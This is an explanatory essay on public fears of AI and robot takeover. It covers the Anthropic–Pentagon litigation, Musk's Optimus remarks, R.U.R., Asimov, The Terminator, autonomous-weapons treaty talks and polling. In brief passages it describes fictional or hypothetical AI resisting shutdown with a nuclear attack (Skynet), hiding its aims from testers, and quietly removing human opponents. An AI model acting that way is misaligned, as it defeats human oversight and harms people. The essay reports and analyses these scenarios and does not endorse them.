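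The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned similar pro-executive rulings before.

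Whatever the court decides, the dispute has exposed a difficulty with the safeguards. According to Steptoe, the majority thought it reasonable to fear that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. But the first safeguard requires AI systems to refuse some orders. An army would have to either accept that its machines might refuse at a bad moment or give up that protection against a coup.

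The other difficulty is that a government with several suppliers is less exposed to a treacherous company, but can also replace a company that refuses its demands. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Elon Musk's company xAI has reportedly had clearance for classified systems since then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon shared his company's principles on human oversight of weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

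A supplier has more influence when nobody else can offer what it has. In April, weeks after the ban, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. But this influence depends on exclusive access, which is one of the dangers. A law that bound the Pentagon and every supplier would protect better. An "all lawful uses" standard excludes only what the law prohibits, and American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

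### Elon Musk's "robot army"

On 22 October 2025 Elon Musk was trying to persuade Tesla's investors to approve a pay package worth up to $1 trillion. Near the end of the company's earnings call, he said he was less worried about the money than about control of Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing.

News outlets quoted different parts of what Musk said. LongPort quotes him asking whether he could be ousted after building "this enormous robot army". In The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*, he says he wouldn't feel comfortable building it without "at least a strong influence", though The Nightly added the name Optimus in square brackets. He wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions, but thought shareholders should still be able to fire him "if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch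 for His Pay Plan* (2025). He doesn't mention weapons in any of these passages.

The remark was probably at least partly a joke. Tesla presents Optimus as a worker, and on the same call Musk talked about it ending poverty and improving healthcare. He had made a similar joke to Tesla's staff in March 2025, saying that 5,000 robots would be the size of a Roman legion and suggesting that they be counted in legions. He was also arguing about his pay at the time, and a frightening phrase helped him explain why he wanted more shares.

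But he was serious about control, having written in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the votes cast. It could raise his share of the votes to roughly 25% over ten years. One of its targets is for Tesla to deliver a million robots.

The robots themselves are a long way behind. In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, was still in research and development and was not doing significant work in the company's factories. Tesla announced that it would stop making two car models and use the space to build Optimus robots, with the goal of eventually making a million a year. That would be more than a hundred times the number of full-size humanoids that manufacturers worldwide sold in 2025.

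If Tesla ever did make a million capable humanoids, it would matter who could command them after they were sold. Tesla already updates the software in its customers' cars remotely. If it could do the same with robots, whoever ran the company might be able to give new instructions to machines in other people's homes and factories. By the military planners' rule of thumb, a million robots as capable as soldiers could control a country of 50 million people. Forethought recommends treating general-purpose robots like military ones if someone could quickly convert them for use in a coup.

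Musk has also moved closer to military planning. In September 2026 Hegseth named him as one of the leaders of Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military capabilities. A man who hopes to build millions of robots is therefore helping to decide what capabilities the armed forces should seek. Three watchdog groups are suing over the panel's secrecy, and a judge has described its activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel doesn't command any forces, so it is not evidence of a plan to seize power.

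His own safeguard is that Tesla could fire him. That is better than nothing, but shareholders would be deciding on behalf of everyone who lived near the robots. It would also work only if the robots' software stopped accepting his orders after he was fired.

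## How has the fear been presented to the public?

Playwrights and film-makers imagined a robot takeover long before any researcher studied one. Famous scientists, arms campaigners and pollsters have since presented their own versions to the public, and people often confuse one version with another.

### Čapek's manufactured workers

In *R.U.R.*, the play that gave robots their name, an island factory makes robots out of an artificial living substance and sells them as cheap labour. (The word comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.) The factory's manager promises that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work. Things then go wrong in stages:

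1. Workers riot against the robots that have replaced them, and people arm the robots to put down the riots.
2. Governments buy robots as soldiers and fight more wars.
3. People stop having children.
4. A scientist secretly makes some robots more like humans, and they begin to resent their masters. One declares that he wants to rule over people.
5. The robots revolt all over the world. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

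Čapek's play is known for its robot revolt, but it contains something like all four kinds of takeover. By the time the robots rebel, people have already lost their jobs, used robots against each other and stopped reproducing. Čapek uses a secret experiment to explain the revolt, but the earlier stages happen just because people are willing to buy robots.

He also noticed that the robots would need a way to make more robots. One of the humans burns the only instructions for making them, so the victorious robots, which wear out in about twenty years, can't replace themselves.

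### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". In his 1942 story "Runaround" he set out three laws that engineers build into every robot. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, unless this would break the first law. It must protect itself, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two.

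People sometimes cite Asimov's laws of robotics as a solution, though many of his plots are about how they fail. In "Runaround", an engineer on Mercury tells a robot to fetch some selenium from a dangerous place. He says it casually, so the order is weak, and the makers have strengthened the robot's self-protection because it was expensive. The robot therefore circles the selenium at the distance where the order and the self-protection balance, while the people who need the selenium run out of time.

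In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy decide that their duty is to humanity as a whole, and they quietly move their opponents out of influential jobs. The machines take over without violence and never break the laws as they understand them, but people no longer decide their own future.

Asimov's laws don't deal with armies or coups. No army could fight with robots that obeyed the first law, which forbids harming people, so its generals would order robots without it. The second law makes robots obey people but doesn't specify which people, and Forethought worries about the same gap in robot soldiers.

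### The Terminator's war machines

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a robot that looks human travels back from 2029 to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. The war it comes from began when Skynet, an American military computer network, launched a nuclear attack. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet does this after its operators try to shut it down, which is close to the motive of Stuart Russell's coffee robot. The plot has much less in common with researchers' scenarios in its speed and its use of robot bodies:

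| | Motive | Speed | What robot bodies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Resentment and a wish to rule | About ten years of sales, then a sudden revolt | Do the work, then the killing |
| *The Terminator* | Self-protection | A nuclear attack, then decades of fighting | Hunt the survivors |
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned goals that people might obstruct | A few years, mostly hidden | Run the factories and power stations |
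| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None needed | Slow, with no single moment of takeover | Replace workers, without having to fight |

Films and newspapers tend to present the fear as a metal skeleton with a gun, because they need something visible and an AI system hiding its aims from its testers is not. Even Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador put the Terminator in the title of an article arguing against the fear.

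In his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on them, says he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" about them (quoted in ICDS, 2018). He also wonders whether people would fear these weapons if the films did not exist.

### Hawking, Musk and the robots that fell over

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself faster and faster, while people evolved too slowly to compete. Elon Musk had said two months earlier that developing AI was like summoning a demon, and Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence. Kevin Warwick had sought publicity for a similar warning in the 1990s, but these men were far more famous.

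Elon Musk's comparison of AI to a demon suggests an evil will, whereas Stephen Hawking worried about misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from ours. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote in 2015.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published two open letters in 2015, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed both. The January letter called for research to keep AI beneficial. The July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It warned of an arms race in cheap weapons that would suit assassins and rulers who wanted to subdue a population. The letters had the same organisers and many of the same signatures, so they were easy to mistake for one warning about rebellious machines.

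The best-known reply to the fear came from a robot contest. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a $2 million prize for a robot that could work in a damaged plant. Less than two weeks before the finals in June 2015, the *New York Times* ran John Markoff's article on the contest under the headline "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away". Twenty-three teams entered the finals. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall and climb some stairs, among other tasks. Three robots completed every task. Many of the others fell over, and videos of the falls were very popular.

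This was a fair description of robots in 2015, but the part about doors is now out of date. Boston Dynamics showed one robot dog opening a door for another in 2018, and some humanoids can now run and get up after a fall. The part about hands is less dated. Armies are also more interested in robots than they were in 2015. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* reports that Israel has used robot dogs in Gaza, and that Foundation was in talks to supply it with up to 1,000 Phantom humanoids for work in the tunnels there, possibly including combat. Foundation is still far from making that many.

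The contest was good evidence only against the film's version of the fear, in which humanoid soldiers take over. It did not show that people could relax about AI, because Hawking was worried about machines that improve their own intelligence, which they could do without being able to open doors. Headlines about Musk's "robot army" make the opposite mistake when they treat machines that can't yet do much factory work as if they were ready to fight.

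### What the "killer robots" campaign objects to

A coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The campaign objects to machines that kill without human judgement. It does not claim that the machines will rebel, although its name sounds like a film title.

In Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that machines cannot understand the value of a human life and that nobody can hold an object responsible when things go wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that these weapons could misidentify people and discriminate against vulnerable groups, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). UN News (2023) also reports a worry that governments will go to war more readily if they think it puts fewer of their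 own soldiers at risk.

All of these things could happen with perfectly obedient machines, though news coverage can blur the difference between them and a rebellion. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times on the latest talks, links the lack of binding rules to experts' warnings about AI "going rogue". At the same talks, the Red Cross raised the more ordinary worry that autonomous weapons are unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not.

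The campaign's demands would still help against one kind of takeover, a coup. If a person had to approve each attack, there would still be some people who could help stop a coup by refusing. But governments are holding the talks under a convention that covers armed conflict, so it would not obviously bind a president who sent armed robots against a crowd at home.

### Guterres's deadline

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made opposing autonomous weapons one of his last causes before leaving office at the end of December. In a joint appeal published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in August, he and the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people autonomously. On 16 November he asked governments to stop the spread of "these merciless weapons",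 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

Reports often describe UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal as a ban by the end of 2026, which is roughly right. He wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others, so a system that shoots down incoming rockets could remain legal. In 2023, he and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), but the Los Angeles Times describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations. Governments have neither started negotiations nor concluded a treaty.

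### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most governments are on his side. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in October calling for negotiations, with 163 votes in favour (164 according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da ONU exige regulamentar armas autônomas "impiedosas"*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

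The detailed talks on killer robots take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. In September their expert group adopted a report, which Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), even though a record number of countries by then wanted to negotiate binding rules.

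The members met again in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining from the viewpoint of someone working to secure a treaty. A clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and delegates seemed unsure what that was. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

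The countries therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the group Løvold works for, called it a two-year delay.

Supporters could also leave the convention and write a treaty without the countries that object. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, and the ICRC (2026) counts that treaty among its successes. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several of Russia's neighbours have since withdrawn. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main makers would probably have the same weakness, putting pressure on the countries outside it without stopping them from building the weapons.

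### The case against a treaty

The United States has made the fullest public case against binding rules, and Russia, India and Turkey share its position, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). In a working paper from 4 November, which the article summarises, the US government proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding document, arguing that governments could update it faster than a treaty as technology changes. It also said that no one has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

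The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out three more arguments that American diplomats use repeatedly: that the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters most; that a fixed standard of human control would handicap an army whose enemies ignored it; and that commanders and operators remain responsible for what their weapons do, so no new rule is needed to establish that responsibility.

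Everyone at the talks agrees that the existing laws apply, but they disagree about whether those laws are specific enough. The American standard of "appropriate" human judgement leaves a great deal to the army's discretion. The argument about enemies is stronger. Checking a drone's software is harder than counting missiles, so a country that kept its word might well face one that did not. But the argument is also a little circular, because the United States and Russia are each other's likely enemies and both oppose the rule that would bind the other.

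The Lieber Institute article uses the war in Gaza to test the American position. Israel's Lavender system suggested tens of thousands of people as targets, and operators reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. At that speed, one operator could approve 180 targets an hour, and at the reported error rate of 10%, about 18 of them would be the wrong people.

A person approved every attack that used Lavender, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Its use still shows how little "human judgement" can mean in practice. A treaty that only required human approval would have allowed it, so the rules would also have to give the operator enough time and information to reject an attack.

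### What do people tell pollsters?

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes him while reporting on a national poll from October. About eight in ten adults in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. "Human control" could mean preventing a rebellion or just having a person check the machine's work.

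Questions about extinction give very different numbers depending on the wording:

- In September 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The same month, Politico's poll of 2,064 adults offered several levels of risk. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).
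- In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 45% were not.

People are more easily concerned about something that could happen than about something that will, which may explain much of the gap between 73% and 41%. YouGov's question also didn't mention AI. The Politico result is the most useful of the three because it separates people who expect AI to destroy humanity from people who only think it possible. Its three groups add up to 63%, but fewer than a third of those people think it is almost certain.

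None of these questions mentions robots or a coup, but one Quinnipiac finding is close to the distinction between machines seizing power and people using machines to seize it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In a poll that covered robots, the main worry was employment. Capelouto (2026), in *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*, reports that people expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, though not their own.

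Gallup asked more precise questions about weapons in 2025. Three more such polls came out in early 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon: ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a technology think tank; ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards; and an earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

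| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | What if other countries develop them first? | 53% support |
| ITIF, February 2026, 1,976 adults | Should the US research or deploy AI-controlled weapons? | 49% research only, 21% deploy |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
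| ARI, March 2026, 2,200 adults | Should AI weapons ever be "allowed to decide on their own when to take a human life"? | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| ARI, the same adults | Should the rules say that "a human operator must approve the use of lethal force"? | 72% support, 13% oppose |

(Only the words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.)

The last two rows show the same people's answers to nearly the same question, yet opposition to machines that decide for themselves is 57% in the first and 72% in the second. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll. Agreeing meant allowing the weapons in the first question and restricting them in the second, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

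Gallup's two questions matter more for policy because support rose by 14 points when people imagined that another country already had the weapons. Hugo de Garis expected defence ministries to reason this way, and evidently many voters do too.

### Do the label and the films change opinions?

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have long accused it of frightening people with its name. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this soon after the campaign began and published the results on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. She had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about giving machines the power to choose targets. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons in both versions, nearly 40% of them strongly.

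With 500 people in each group, though, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to interest journalists, and she thought it had worked.

She and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the films' influence, as they explain in Good Authority. They asked another 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half were asked before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half were asked afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition. Only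 a few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their views in their own words.

This partly answers Scharre's question about whether people would fear the weapons without the films. Most people seem to have other reasons. But researchers can only remind survey respondents of *The Terminator*, and cannot compare them with people who grew up without it. If the films had shaped everybody's opinions decades ago, a reminder might have no further effect. The link with heavy viewing is also hard to interpret, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about untrustworthy ones.

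Neither experiment showed anyone a picture of a Terminator, and both took place before chatbots made AI part of daily life.

### Does talk of takeover distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of a future takeover distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented social, economic and environmental harms.

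However, an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with about 10,800 participants found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that one worry displaces another in people's minds. It doesn't settle what happens in institutions, where the limits are stricter because a regulator concerned about two problems may have only enough inspectors for one.

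*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one form of the complaint into two steps. Talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment in AI, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. A simpler explanation for the boom is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and their investment then made more people worry about existential risk.

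*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to societies now can make later catastrophes more likely. If AI-generated lies make voters trust nothing, for example, governments will find it harder to agree on safeguards against a coup. This gives even someone who cares only about takeover a reason to work on present harms, though it doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

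The Geneva talks are a useful case because autonomous weapons are a present danger that diplomats have discussed for over a decade. The talks stalled when Russia and the United States objected to particular words, and there is no sign that fear of a machine rebellion played a part. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both of the 2015 letters, was still pressing for a weapons treaty in November, so at least one organisation has worked on both autonomous weapons and takeover for eleven years. A fuller test would compare spending by funders and regulators on present harms before and after takeover became a popular subject.

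Rebellion stories could also distract people from the risk that humans will use robots to stage a coup. In *The Terminator*, the humans are all on the same side, and none of them uses the machines to rule the others. Judging by Quinnipiac's September poll, though, these stories have not misled most of the public, who already fear what people will do with AI more than what AI will do by itself.
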